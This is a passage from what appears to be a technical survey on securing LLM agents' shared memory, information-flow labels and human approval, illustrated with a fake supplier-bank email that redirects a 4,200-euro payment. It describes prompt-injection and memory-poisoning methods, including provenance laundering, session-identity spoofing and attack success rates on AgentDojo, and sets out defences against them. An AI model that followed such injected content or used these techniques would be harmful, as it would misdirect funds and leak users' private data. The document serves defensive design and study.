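Even correct labels may not cover every flow. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL can miss information that a program reveals by not taking a step. If a program changes a public value only when an account balance is low, an unchanged value reveals that the balance is not low but is still labeled public. FIDES does not track such indirect flows either. Garby and colleagues' own system has a machine-checked proof for its flow tracking, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The proof covers how labels move but not whether a developer chose the right ones.

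Text can also mislead without changing which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the isolated model return an empty summary. The agent still sends the summary to the right person, as planned, but the summary is useless. An accurate summary of a false email would do Alice more harm. She reads that the supplier has changed banks and tells the assistant to pay the new account. The account number now comes from her, so the software treats it as trusted.

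Knowing where a statement came from does not establish whether it is true. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a decision from data that merely influences it, since a false entry in memory can cause an action without justifying it. The register could contain an old account number, and a payment to that account would pass every label check.

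### Trust labels in products

Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 production systems and found that none exposed trust labels to users as of April 2026, although eight of the research papers they reviewed proposed such labels or something similar. They attribute this to labels requiring people to think about the origin of data in a way that does not match how they normally understand their work. They do not think effort alone explains the gap, because simpler versions exist. The low completion rates on AgentDojo suggest another reason, since a product that refuses half its tasks would be hard to sell. Products have changed quickly since April, so the count may be out of date.

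The survey's explanation applies mainly to labels that users have to set or interpret. A firm could assign labels centrally, as it already does with payment limits, and show staff only the result. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that approval prompts could show where the data came from. If a prompt showed that the account number came from an email and does not match the supplier register, Alice could understand it without knowing anything about joins or integrity levels.

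## Who may read shared memory

Before paying the invoice, Alice's assistant looks up the supplier in a memory it shares with the firm's other agents. Some entries come from Alice's past conversations and some from Bob's. Even if every entry has a correct record of its source, the firm still has to decide who may read each entry.

Shared memory is stored information that more than one agent or user can read or change across sessions. A model writes each entry after a conversation, often in only a sentence or two. When a later request arrives, software searches for entries with a related meaning and adds the best matches to the model's context.

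### How it differs from files and messages

An entry in shared memory stays available to other people's agents after a session ends. The text in a context window, which is what a model can use in one call, is lost at that point unless software saves it. An agent that writes to shared memory also doesn't know who will read the entry, whereas an agent that sends a message chooses the recipient. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) describes both kinds of system, including some that share a pool of past questions and answers and others that work like an instant-messaging service.

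Shared memory most closely resembles a document store, which holds files that people wrote, each with an owner and a list of permitted readers. This works because each file remains a separate unit, so anyone who may read a contract may read all of it.

Memory entries have no clear boundaries, because a model extracts a sentence from a conversation, summarises several others and merges the result with an older entry. One entry might combine a confidential contract, a public price list and a remark by Bob. If the entry has the same readers as the contract, Bob may be unable to read his own remark, but if it has the same readers as the price list, everyone can see the contract terms. Users also get entries through a search by meaning instead of opening them by name, so Alice can receive an entry she didn't ask for or know existed.

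File-style permissions still work if the system stores only finished work. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a workspace that contains task settings, generated code and version history but never conversations. Owners control the workspace, stewards can edit it, and viewers can load and query it. However, agents cannot share what they learn incidentally, which is much of the reason for having a memory.

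According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), current multi-agent frameworks either share all memory or give each agent its own store. Sharing all memory leaks private information, and separate stores prevent agents from learning from each other.

### Collaborative Memory: rights that follow the sources

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li et al., 2025) develops a read rule that falls between these extremes. Earlier work such as *INMS* (Gao and Zhang, 2024) let agents contribute to a common pool, but Rezazadeh and colleagues object that it overlooked restrictions on individual users.

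Their system stores permissions as two graphs. One links each user to the agents that user may call, and the other links each agent to the resources it may access, such as databases and tools. Administrators can add or remove links at any time. Let A(u, t) be the agents that user u may call at time t, and R(a, t) the resources that agent a may access at time t.

Memory has a private tier, where each user sees only their own entries, and a shared tier. After an agent answers, a language model turns the answer into entries for both tiers. Its instructions for the shared tier are to keep generally useful knowledge and remove details about the user.

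Each entry m also has a provenance record that nobody can alter. It contains the time of creation, the user, the set A(m) of agents that contributed and the set R(m) of resources they accessed. User u, working through agent a, may read the entry at time t if

A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t).

To read an entry, the user must be allowed to call every agent that helped create it, and the agent now serving the user must be allowed to access every resource used to create it. The formula does not distinguish between the private and shared tiers, so on its own it would let Alice read one of Bob's private entries whenever she and her agent had these permissions. The system is meant to prevent this by searching each user's private entries separately from the shared ones.

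### Two users, two agents and three resources

Suppose the supplier is a print shop that also makes Bob's brochures. The firm has an invoice agent, which can access the supplier register and the invoice mailbox, and a marketing agent, which can access the supplier register and the campaign plan. Alice may call both agents and Bob only the marketing agent. The shared tier contains four entries about the print shop:

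| Entry | Agent that contributed | Resource accessed |
|---|---|---|
| Account number | Invoice agent | Supplier register |
| Dispute over a late fee | Invoice agent | Invoice mailbox |
| Brochures need ten days' notice | Marketing agent | Campaign plan |
| Phone number | Marketing agent | Supplier register |

The firm then withdraws the marketing agent's access to the register. Applying the condition before and after gives:

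| Reader | Readable before | Readable after |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, through the invoice agent | Account number, fee dispute, phone number | The same three |
| Alice, through the marketing agent | Account number, brochure notice, phone number | Brochure notice |
| Bob, through the marketing agent | Brochure notice, phone number | Brochure notice |

Even before the change, Bob could not read the entry with the account number, because he isn't allowed to call the invoice agent that wrote it. The marketing agent could have looked up the same number for him in the register, so access to the entry is more restricted than access to its source. After the change, the marketing agent can't read the phone number that it saved, although Alice can still get it through the invoice agent.

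Merging entries can only reduce the number of readers. If software combined the fee dispute and the brochure notice into one entry, a reader would need an agent with access to both the mailbox and the campaign plan. No agent has access to both, so nobody could read the merged entry.

### What the experiments measured

Rezazadeh and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, five users asked 2,556 questions about 609 news articles through six specialist agents. Sharing memory reduced calls to the article databases by up to 61% compared with separate memories, and accuracy was similar. Every user could call every agent, so this experiment didn't test the access rule.

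The second experiment gave four business roles different rights, and only the strategy director could call all four agents. Sharing memory again reduced the number of calls, but the experiment could not measure accuracy because the 200 invented business tasks had no correct answers to compare against.

The third experiment raised the number of links between users and agents from 5 to 25 during the run, then cut it back to 5. Five users put the same 100 science questions to five agents at nine stages. Accuracy rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and then dropped to 0.37. Calls to resources fell from 0.46 per question at the first stage to 0.06 at the last, presumably because the agents could reuse stored entries. Repeating identical questions makes reuse unusually easy, so a firm would probably see a smaller drop in calls.

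In one case, a user asked how humidity changes the colour of irradiated wood, and the stored answer later helped another user with a question about moisture in insulating paper. Both users were allowed to call the chemistry agent.

To show that the system respected permissions, Rezazadeh and colleagues counted the agents and resources that each user's questions reached, and all of them fell within the granted links. Nobody tried to extract a forbidden entry, and the count does not cover the wording of the entries that users received. They acknowledge that relying on language models can occasionally lead to policy breaches.

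### Where the check can sit

A read rule needs an enforcement point, and there are several places to put it.

| Place | What happens to an entry Alice may not read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The model receives it with an instruction not to reveal it | The model may reveal it anyway |
| The agent's own code, after the search | The search returns it and the agent's code removes it | One agent without the filter is enough for a leak |
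| The search index | The search never considers it | A wrong label on the entry goes unnoticed |
| A layer beneath the agents | The layer removes it before building the prompt | A mistake about who is asking opens the wrong person's memory |

The prompt is the weakest place to enforce read permissions, because the model may not follow the instruction. In Uppala's tests, an instruction did not reliably keep models away from forbidden tools. Filtering after the search is safer, because ordinary software removes forbidden entries before the model receives them. But it can also hide entries that Alice is allowed to read. If the search returns the ten closest matches and nine of them are Bob's private entries, she gets one result, even if several of her own entries ranked just below the cut-off.

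### AIM: filtering inside the index

AIM, a memory service from Microsoft, puts the check in the index. Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, give each entry an owner and one of two labels, public or private. User u may read entry m if

m is public, or m is private and u owns it.

The index stores each entry as a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a search finds the entries whose numbers are closest to those of the request. AIM applies the read condition during this search, so other people's private entries are never considered and cannot displace Alice's own from the results. AIM's prompt also includes an instruction for the model to perform no memory operation when someone asks for another user's private information.

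A language model assigns the labels. It is instructed to treat team deadlines and company announcements as signs of a public entry, and personal preferences, schedules, health and finances as signs of a private one. This makes AIM easier to deploy than a system that requires users to label entries themselves.

To test AIM, Johnson and colleagues built a benchmark of 672 messages from 93 simulated users, covering coding, customer support, education and travel. A model generated the messages and people checked them. AIM chose the expected label in 89.5% to 96.0% of cases, depending on which of five models it used. About 73% of the benchmark's distinct memories are private, so a program that labelled everything private would score fairly well.

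The score also covers only cases where AIM's action could be paired with an expected one. At best, AIM chose exactly the right set of memory operations for 58.8% of messages, or 70.5% after an adjustment for earlier mistakes. The benchmark includes 60 attempts to access other users' information, but Johnson and colleagues report no separate leak rate for them.

AIM also scored lower than Mem0, a simpler memory system without AIM's privacy labels, on questions from a single-user benchmark that need one stored fact (0.28 compared with 0.67). Johnson and colleagues attribute the gap partly to AIM's steps for classifying and merging entries. They ran this test only once, and it does not cover sharing between users.

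The two labels, public and private, are too coarse for the print shop. Bob can read the fee dispute if it is public, but if it is private, only Alice can, which shuts out a colleague in finance who takes over the invoice. Johnson and colleagues suggest, as future work, limiting public entries to groups of users.

### Kernel-managed memory: a check beneath the agents

An operating system's kernel, the core that controls access to the machine, enforces file permissions by checking every request rather than relying on each program to respect them. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026) applies this idea to agents, using a framework called AIOS. One agent records lasting facts about the user and another records current tasks. A third answers the user but never searches the memory itself. The kernel searches it, removes entries the agent isn't allowed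 to read and adds the rest to the agent's prompt.

An agent may read an entry if it owns the entry or if the entry's sharing policy is "shared". The kernel treats an entry with a missing or malformed policy as private. This rule separates agents, whereas AIM's rule separates users. To keep users apart, the kernel works out whose memory to search before it applies the rule.

The main weakness is how the kernel identifies the user. If a request doesn't name one, the kernel falls back on the most recently registered session, then on a list of users it has seen, and finally on the agent's own identifier. Lum and Zhang point out that a hostile agent might register itself as someone else's latest session. The kernel would then apply its rule correctly, but to the wrong person's memory. They have not tested this attack. A firm could avoid the fallback by accepting only identities from logins the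 host has checked.

Lum and Zhang ran 1,800 trials with three models and four ways of supplying memory. A judge model scored from 1 to 5 how well each answer used the user's profile. The table gives the results for GPT-4o:

| Source of the context | Use of profile | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel-managed memory | 4.69 | 7.5 seconds |
| The full profile and task description in the prompt | 4.61 | 19.2 seconds |
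| An ordinary search over the same text | 1.84 | 10.8 seconds |
| Mem0, with every entry private | 1.05 | 3.9 seconds |

The comparison with the full text is the most informative. The kernel matched the full text on two of the three models, did slightly worse on the third, and was 15–61% faster. Its large lead over Mem0 mostly reflects the value of sharing, because Lum and Zhang had configured Mem0 so that no agent could read another's entries, which left the answering agent with almost nothing to work with. They instead attribute the lead to the kernel's handling of identity and the order of writes.

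The headline result of no exposures in 450 trials is weak evidence that the kernel's filter protects privacy. Those trials used the private Mem0 set-up, which ran without the kernel's orchestration, so they barely tested the filter. Another 450 trials with sharing switched on give better evidence that the filter works in normal use. The kernel retrieved 1,798 entries in those trials, and none was of the conversation type that is private by default. Neither set of trials included an attacker or a mixture of sharing settings.

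### A private fact in a shared summary

Suppose Bob tells the marketing agent that he is having surgery in June and will approve brochures late. The agent saves this privately and writes a shared entry: "Brochure approvals will be late in June because the approver is having surgery." The model has removed Bob's name, as instructed, but everyone at the firm knows that Bob approves brochures and can tell that the surgery is his.

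The condition in Collaborative Memory would let Alice read this entry. She may call the marketing agent, so the first half holds. Bob typed the fact himself, so the agent accessed no resource and R(m) is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the second half holds too. The provenance record lists Bob as the contributor, but the condition does not use that field. The condition protects secrets that come from restricted resources much better than secrets that people mention in conversation.

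AIM makes one type of such leak less likely. When it looks for duplicates of a private entry, it compares the entry only with the same user's private entries, so it does not merge Bob's secrets with Alice's. However, it can still label the summary public. Lum and Zhang also cite work in which harmless interactions caused leaks between users without an attacker.

Sometimes a firm wants people to read a summary but not its sources. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* gives the example of a project manager's agent that sees summaries of a developer agent's work but not the code. Collaborative Memory would block the summary because its provenance includes the code repository. Sharing the summary would require a separate rule for releasing summaries, and someone would have to check that each one left out the confidential details.

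Deletion has the same problem. If Bob deletes his private entry about the surgery, the shared summary remains unless the system recorded that the summary came from that entry. *GateMem* (2026) is a benchmark for shared memory with 91 long episodes and 2,218 hidden checks. It tests whether agents remain useful, keep information from people who aren't allowed to see it, and can no longer recover what a user has deleted. The experiments found that these goals were consistently in tension across the models and memory designs tested.

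### A right withdrawn after use

Collaborative Memory checks the current links at every read, so withdrawing a right immediately blocks later reads but does not undo earlier ones. If the marketing agent loses access to the register at 14:00, the phone number it read on Bob's behalf at 13:50 is still in its context and on his screen. The firm can end the session to clear the context, as it would after revoking a token, but Bob still knows the number.

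New entries are a harder problem. At 13:55 the agent might have used the phone number in a shared note about how to reach the print shop. The provenance of that note includes the resources "accessed during its creation", and it's unclear whether reading an old entry counts as accessing the register. If it doesn't, the note remains readable after 14:00. A safe system would let a new entry inherit sources in the way that information flow control combines labels:

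R(new) = R(direct) ∪ R(m₁) ∪ … ∪ R(mₖ),

where R(direct) is the set of resources the agent accessed itself and m₁ to mₖ are the entries it read. The set of contributing agents would grow in the same way. Withdrawing access to the register would then block the note as well.

Making entries inherit the access restrictions of their sources matters more as the memory fills up, because agents increasingly read old entries instead of the original resources. But inheritance also causes label creep, in which entries accumulate restrictions as agents reuse them to write new ones. After a few rounds of reuse, few agents may be able to read the resulting entry.

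### A private entry marked as shared

AIM's index enforces whatever label the model assigns. If the model labels Bob's surgery as public, the index will return it to anyone whose question is close enough in meaning. The search is working correctly, so an access log would contain nothing unusual.

A 4% error rate would mean 40 wrong labels in 1,000 entries. Marking a public fact private makes the memory less useful, while marking a private fact public exposes it to every user. Johnson and colleagues do not report the two kinds of error separately, so readers cannot tell from the 96.0% figure how many private entries AIM would expose.

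Some messages have no single correct label. In one benchmark example, a customer writes that a package seems delayed and asks whether the weather is to blame. The delay of that package concerns only the customer, but information about a storm that holds up deliveries is useful to everyone. Splitting the message into two entries would solve this case, provided the model detects both facts.

A safer default is to keep an entry private unless there is a clear reason to share it, as the kernel design does when an entry lacks a valid policy. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further by separating an agent's local memory from the institution's shared memory and explicitly deciding which entries move from one to the other. For the surgery, the agent could show Bob the proposed shared entry and let him shorten it to "Brochure approvals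 will be late in June". But if it asked him about every entry, he would probably soon approve them without reading them, or stop sharing anything.

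## Who may write to shared memory

The read rules let Alice's assistant see the print shop's account number in shared memory, but they don't determine whether the agent that saved the number should have been allowed to save it. Lum and Zhang acknowledge that their kernel guarantees who can see an entry but not that its content is sound.

Write authority is the right to change what later readers get from shared memory. It covers four acts, and a firm may want to give each to different people or agents:

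| Act | Example | Who might hold the right |
|---|---|---|
| Add | An agent saves a new supplier's delivery times | Any agent that deals with suppliers |
| Replace | An agent changes the account number stored for the print shop | The finance department |
| Delete | An agent removes the note about the late-fee dispute | The user who created the note, or an administrator |
| Promote | Bob's private note about the print shop becomes readable by every agent | Bob, together with whoever is responsible for the shared memory |

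Permission to add entries to shared memory can have the same effect as permission to replace them. AIM lets only the user who created an entry replace or delete it, even if the entry is public, so Bob's agent cannot overwrite an account number that Alice saved. But Bob's agent can still add a second entry with a different number, and agents that prefer the newest entry will use that one instead.

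### Writing as a delayed action

Suppose the firm has a mail agent that may read supplier emails and add entries to shared memory but may not use the payment tool. On Monday it reads the message about the print shop's new bank and saves the new account number. On Thursday Alice asks her assistant to pay the invoice. The assistant finds the account number in memory and sends 4,200 euros to that account.

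The mail agent never made a payment, but its note determined where the money went. Permission to write entries that a paying agent relies on therefore gives some control over payments. A firm that reviews only the mail agent's own tools would probably rate it as harmless.

The delay also makes the problem harder to detect. By Thursday the email is no longer in any agent's context, and a filter that looks for suspicious text finds only a short factual note in the firm's own memory. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can drop the source when it condenses what an agent has read into a memory entry, so that an outsider's claim looks like the user's own history or an established procedure. Someone can exploit this to corrupt a memory, but a model can also drop the source when no one is attacking.

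Xu and colleagues tested several open models as memory writers. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, the models wrote an entry that gave outside content more authority than it deserved in 95.8% to 100% of the hostile cases. With one small model, only 8.3% of the attacks led to the harmful action, but 99% produced such an entry. A low attack success rate is therefore poor evidence that memory is free of these entries.

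### Storing a claim must not raise its trust

Xu and colleagues propose that a stored claim should have no more authority than its least trusted source. For a claim q, such as an account number, let supp(q) be the observations that support it. The rule is

auth(q) ≤ min {auth(o) : o ∈ supp(q)}.

Each claim in an entry has its own rank. If an entry combines an amount that Alice confirmed with an account number from an email, the amount keeps its high rank and the account number keeps its low one.

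The PPMF system ranks the sources of memory entries, from lowest to highest, as unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Before a tool call runs, ordinary software finds the entries that support the call's arguments and checks the lowest rank among them. A call that only reads data requires a rank of at least external, while payments, other changes and new credentials require a user's confirmation. The platform records that confirmation from an event in the user interface, so the words "confirmed by Alice" in the text of an entry have no effect. Each confirmation covers only the same user, target and type of action.

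The mail agent's note would therefore rank as external and could not support a payment. An entry copied from the supplier register would rank as trusted tool output, which is also too low, so the firm would have to confirm the entry or lower the threshold.

In 30 attacks on synthetic tasks, with Qwen2.5-14B writing the memories, an undefended agent carried out the harmful action in 93.3% of cases. With PPMF it never did, and all 12 legitimate, confirmed actions went through. The zero follows largely from the design, since PPMF refuses high-risk calls without a confirmation and the attackers could not create one. Tests with damaged records are more informative:

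| Damage to the records | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on legitimate actions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of source information missing | None | 81.4% succeeded |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | Not the focus of the test |
| 10% of risk labels set too low | 11.2% | Not the focus of the test |

PPMF becomes more restrictive when information is missing and unsafe when information is false. If someone persuades Alice to confirm the false account, PPMF will accept it. Xu and colleagues tested only single agents, so their tests did not cover memory shared between users or the passing of authority from one agent to another.

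Storing an entry should not widen its audience either. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, includes both limits among the rules such systems should preserve. It describes a governed system in which new entries start in quarantine and become usable only after their authority and source are checked.

Promoting an entry makes a deliberate exception to the limit on who can read it, so the system should record each promotion as a separate act. The entry's text is not enough to decide whether to allow the promotion. *MAP-Graph* (2026) points out that a score computed from the text alone cannot show whether an earlier entry it was derived from was private, untrusted or revoked. MAP-Graph therefore stores links to each entry's sources and parent entries, along with the entry's owner, visibility and an optional trust label.

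Even with those links, promoting an entry takes two decisions, one about whether others may see it and one about whether they should rely on it. Bob can agree to share his note about the print shop, but that doesn't qualify him to vouch for the account number in it.

### Checks before writing and filters before reading

Checking only at payment leaves the false number in memory, where other agents can still read it. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) propose SSGM, a design that also checks entries before storing them. They present it as a framework for future research and report no experiments.

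SSGM protects a set of core facts. Let M_core be those facts and ΔM a proposed change to memory. SSGM rejects the change if

ΔM ∧ M_core ⊨ ⊥,

meaning that the two together imply a contradiction. If the print shop's registered account is a core fact, SSGM rejects the mail agent's note. If the supplier is new and has no registered account, there is nothing for the note to contradict, and it passes.

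SSGM would also reject a genuine change of bank. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a user who moves house, but leave open how software could distinguish an update from an error. The firm could handle such changes by letting only the finance department replace core facts and sending it every rejected change for review.

Before an agent reads an entry, SSGM checks that the agent has permission, that the entry comes from a trusted source and that it is still fresh. Freshness declines with the time t since the last successful retrieval:

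w(t) = exp(−(t/η)^κ),

where η sets how long entries last and κ sets the shape of the decline. With η = 90 days and κ = 1, an entry that nobody has used for 180 days has a weight of about 0.14. SSGM removes or archives entries whose weight falls below a threshold.

How recently agents used an entry is a weak guide to whether it is true. If unused entries expire, the system could lose the correct account number of a supplier that the firm pays once a year but would keep a false number that agents use every week.

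### MemClaw and its four failure modes

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of MemClaw, a memory service in live use. Each customer organisation is a tenant, and its agents belong to groups called fleets. Every entry records its writer, content, audience, time and origin. An entry can also store a fact in structured form, such as "print shop", "account" and the account number.

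MemClaw is meant to prevent four kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised leakage | A marketing agent reads finance's note about the late fee | A check of the reader's rights against the entry's audience |
| Stale propagation | The assistant pays the old account after finance has updated it | A write mode that makes the entry searchable before reporting success |
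| Persisting contradictions | Two account numbers for the print shop both remain current | A detector that marks the older one as outdated |
| Lost provenance | Nobody can find out which agent saved the number | A record of the writer and links to earlier entries |

An agent's trust level determines its rights to shared memory. Level 0 allows only reading within the agent's own fleet, level 1 adds writing there, level 2 adds reading from other fleets, and level 3 adds writing to them. The levels do not distinguish between adding an entry and replacing one. Reassigning an entry to another agent requires level 3, even within one fleet. Margalit et al. consider this too strict, because passing knowledge to a colleague's agent is routine work, whereas moving entries between fleets is an administrative task.

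### What the live tests exposed

Margalit and colleagues built a test program, ArgusFleet, and ran it against MemClaw on 30 May 2026.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Searches for entries the agent should not see | 72 of 164 returned the entry |
| Searches for new entries by agents in the same fleet | 117 of 120 found the entry |
| Searches for those new entries by agents in other fleets | None of 80 found the entry |
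| Pairs of contradictory writes, where MemClaw accepted both | The newer value replaced the older one in all 90 |
| Chains of four linked entries | All 50 led back to the right writers |

The zero for other fleets does not cancel out the 72 leaks, because the two tests used different entries and searches.

Another leak came from reading an entry directly by its identifier. An agent at level 1 could fetch an entry from another fleet, which should require level 2. MemClaw had correctly identified the agent, but the code for direct reads checked only the tenant. After a repair the next day, the service refused all 36 forbidden reads in a new test. Margalit and colleagues report no retest for search, where the 72 leaks occurred.

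The contradiction test showed that MemClaw runs its checks in the wrong order. It looks for near-duplicates before it saves an entry and for contradictions afterwards. "The print shop's account is A" and "The print shop's account is B" are almost identical sentences, so the duplicate check can reject the second before the contradiction check runs. The duplicate check rejected 206 of 400 writes, partly because the test program produced sentences with too little variety. Margalit and colleagues suggest running the contradiction check first when an entry contains a structured fact. Until the order is changed, MemClaw could reject a correct new account number from finance as a duplicate.

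Fixing the order would create a different problem for the invoice. In the tests, the detector resolved contradictions by always replacing the older value with the newer one, so the mail agent's false account number would replace the correct one. The firm would need a rule that only finance can replace an account number, regardless of which entry is newer.

In the provenance test, ArgusFleet supplied the link to the previous entry with each write. The result therefore shows only that MemClaw preserves the links it receives, not whether it would detect a missing or false one.

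When MemClaw finished processing new entries before confirming the write, they were available immediately. The median write took 1.8 seconds in the contradiction test, and about 1% of completed writes took 19 seconds or more. Lum and Zhang's kernel instead makes readers wait for unfinished writes, by default for up to five seconds, and then proceeds without them. Proceeding is reasonable for a chat assistant, but a payment should stop if an update to the account number is still pending.

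Margalit and colleagues tested their own product on a single tenant and did not compare it with another system. They published the test program and logs and reported their failures prominently, which makes the results more credible. An independent test would still be stronger evidence, especially for the claim that MemClaw keeps different customers' memories separate, which ArgusFleet did not measure.

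### Harm without an attacker

A true entry written in good faith can still mislead a later user. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital database. One user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition and later applies it to a question from a user who means the calendar year.

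Yang and colleagues wrote 34 personal conventions, each reasonable for the user who introduced it, and paired each with up to three related tasks from another user. GPT-4o could do all these tasks correctly without the stored convention. The experiment covered two hospital databases and a simulated Slack workspace, and they ran each pair three times. They then repeated the experiment with a model that rewrote each interaction before storage. This model removed personal conventions, or stored nothing if it could not separate them from the useful content.

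| Data | Runs that went wrong | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III hospital database | 59.6% | 41% |
| eICU hospital database | 70.7% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 57.4% | 6% |

Cleaning worked well for conversations but less well for the databases, where the memory also contained program code. For example, the model removed a rounding rule from the text but left it in the code, which the agent then reused. Many of the errors were hard to notice. On eICU without cleaning, 98% of the failures were wrong answers rather than missing ones.

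Yang and colleagues found that an agent readily applies one user's convention to another user's work when the two look similar. They chose conventions and tasks that were likely to clash, so their percentages don't measure how often this happens in ordinary offices.

The same could happen with invoices if Alice asks the assistant to round the print shop's bills to the nearest hundred euros for a budget forecast. If the assistant saves this as a general rule, it could later pay 4,200 euros on a colleague's bill for 4,180. Read and write permissions would not prevent the mistake, because Alice was allowed to save the note and her colleague was allowed to read it. The assistant would have to record that the rule applies only to forecasts and check this before using it. Yang and colleagues suggest recording the user, task and scope with each entry and validating it again before another user's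 agent relies on it.

### Undoing a bad write

Some errors will get past every check, so the firm also needs a way to reverse them. If the memory keeps only the latest version of each entry, the correct account number is lost once an agent overwrites it. Alongside the working memory, SSGM therefore keeps a log of the original observations that agents can add to but not change.

The log also limits the errors that build up as a model repeatedly summarises its own summaries. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total could reach Tε after T rewrites. If the system corrects the memory against the log every N rewrites, at most Nε builds up between corrections, plus whatever error each correction leaves behind. Lam and colleagues' proof assumes that the correction works. Correction cannot help if the original email was false, although the log would still show that the number came from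 an email.

*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) finds that routine conversations can gradually distort what a personal agent stores, until the agent no longer handles security the way the user wants. The paper's defence, StateGuard, is a more immediate form of rollback. It inspects changes when the agent writes them back to storage after each task, and reverses only the dangerous ones.

Reversing one entry in shared memory may not be enough, because other agents may have copied the number into their own notes. Links between entries, as in *MAP-Graph*, let the firm find those notes if each agent recorded what it read. Such tools are still rare. Ding and colleagues found rollback in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieval.

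Rollback is a powerful form of writing because it can replace many entries at once. Restoring last week's memory would bring back the correct account number, but it could also bring back the note about Bob's surgery that he has since deleted. A permanent log creates the same conflict because it keeps both the evidence an investigator needs and the information a user wants erased. Ding and colleagues found no settled way to meet both needs.

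Restoring the memory also does not recover the 4,200 euros. The firm has to ask the bank to return the money. To find any other payments to the same account, it needs a record of which entries each payment relied on. If the firm restarts the assistant from an earlier state, the assistant may repeat payments it already made, unless the payment server detects the duplicates.

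## Approval by a person

Progent, PRUDENTIA and PPMF all refer their hardest cases to a person. Runtime approval, which pauses an agent until a person allows or refuses a proposed action, is also common in products. Wang and colleagues found it in 15 of the 21 production systems they surveyed.

All of these systems treat a "yes" as authority to act. It deserves that weight only if four conditions hold:

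1. The person has the right to grant the action.
2. The person understands what the action will do.
3. The answer covers this action and no other.
4. The action that runs is the one the person saw.

### A poor payment prompt and a better one

Suppose Alice's assistant has read the email about the print shop's new bank and proposes to pay 4,200 euros into the new account. A poor prompt would look like this:

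> The assistant wants to use the payment tool.
>
> Allow / Always allow / Deny

Alice clicks "Allow", but her answer fails all four conditions. She may pay suppliers, but the firm's policy reserves payments to unregistered accounts for the finance staff. She doesn't know that the money is going to a new account. The prompt gives no amount or recipient, so her answer could apply to any payment. Because she saw no details, nobody can check afterwards that the payment matched what she approved. If the host has the model generate the call again, the model could fill in a different account number.

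A better prompt goes to a member of the finance staff:

> Pay the print shop 4,200 euros for invoice 318?
>
> The account ends in 7702. The account in the supplier register ends in 1145.
>
> The new number comes from an email that arrived on Monday.
>
> The firm may not be able to recall this payment.
>
> Hold while I call the supplier / Use the registered account / Pay the new account once / Refuse

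The host should fill in these details from the proposed call and the register, not from the model's description, because the email may have misled the model. If the clerk approves, the host sends the stored call unchanged. The host has to ask again if any value changes.

Even with this prompt, the clerk cannot tell whether the email is genuine. To check, the clerk has to call the supplier on a number the firm already had, so the first option is to hold the payment.

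The second condition is harder to meet when an agent runs commands on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an approval prompt for `python3 setup.py`. The prompt shows the exact command, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and the person doesn't know what that code will do.

### What to ask about, and how long the answer lasts

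An approval can cover more than a single tool call. The choice affects how much the person can know when answering.

| What the person approves | Invoice example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One call | Pay 4,200 euros to a given account | Whether several approved calls together cause harm |
| A change to a file | Replace the account number in the supplier register | Which later payments will use the new number |
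| A plan | Find the invoice, check the register, pay | Values the agent has not read yet |
| Wider access | Use the payment tool for the rest of the day | Every payment the agent will make |

Designers must also decide when an agent needs a person's approval. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that Singapore's governance framework for agents lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user as triggers for human approval. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends letting agents read without approval, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applying stricter rules to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It advises against letting a language model assign the final risk rating if it reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because the text could cause it to rate a dangerous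 request as safe.

Products differ in which actions need a person's approval. Zhong and colleagues compared the built-in file tools of six coding agents. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask before changing a file in the user's project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor make the change without asking.

Systems also differ in the responses they let a person give. The agent framework LangChain lets a person approve, edit or reject a tool call. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences and refused some high-risk tasks. On sensitive sites such as email, its "watch mode" required the user to supervise it.

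An approval may last for one call, for a session or until someone withdraws it. AWS accepts lasting approvals for routine work if each covers a specific command, set of parameters or resource and the firm can revoke it. It rejects approvals that cover every future operation of one type, such as "Always allow" for payments. Withdrawing an approval is often difficult. Wang and colleagues found only two systems with any way to narrow an agent's scope after someone had widened it.

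Designers also have to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or blocking the action. If silence counted as consent, an attacker could get an action approved by waiting until no reviewer was available.

### Confirmation and return of control in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, offers two forms of approval. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* compares them using an assistant that books time off for employees.

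The simpler form is user confirmation. The developer marks the functions that need it, such as booking or cancelling leave. When the model chooses one of these, Bedrock sends the function's name and parameters to the application, which shows them to the employee. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* explains that each proposed call has its own identifier and that the function runs only if the answer is "CONFIRM". An employee who notices a wrong start date can reject the request but cannot correct it.

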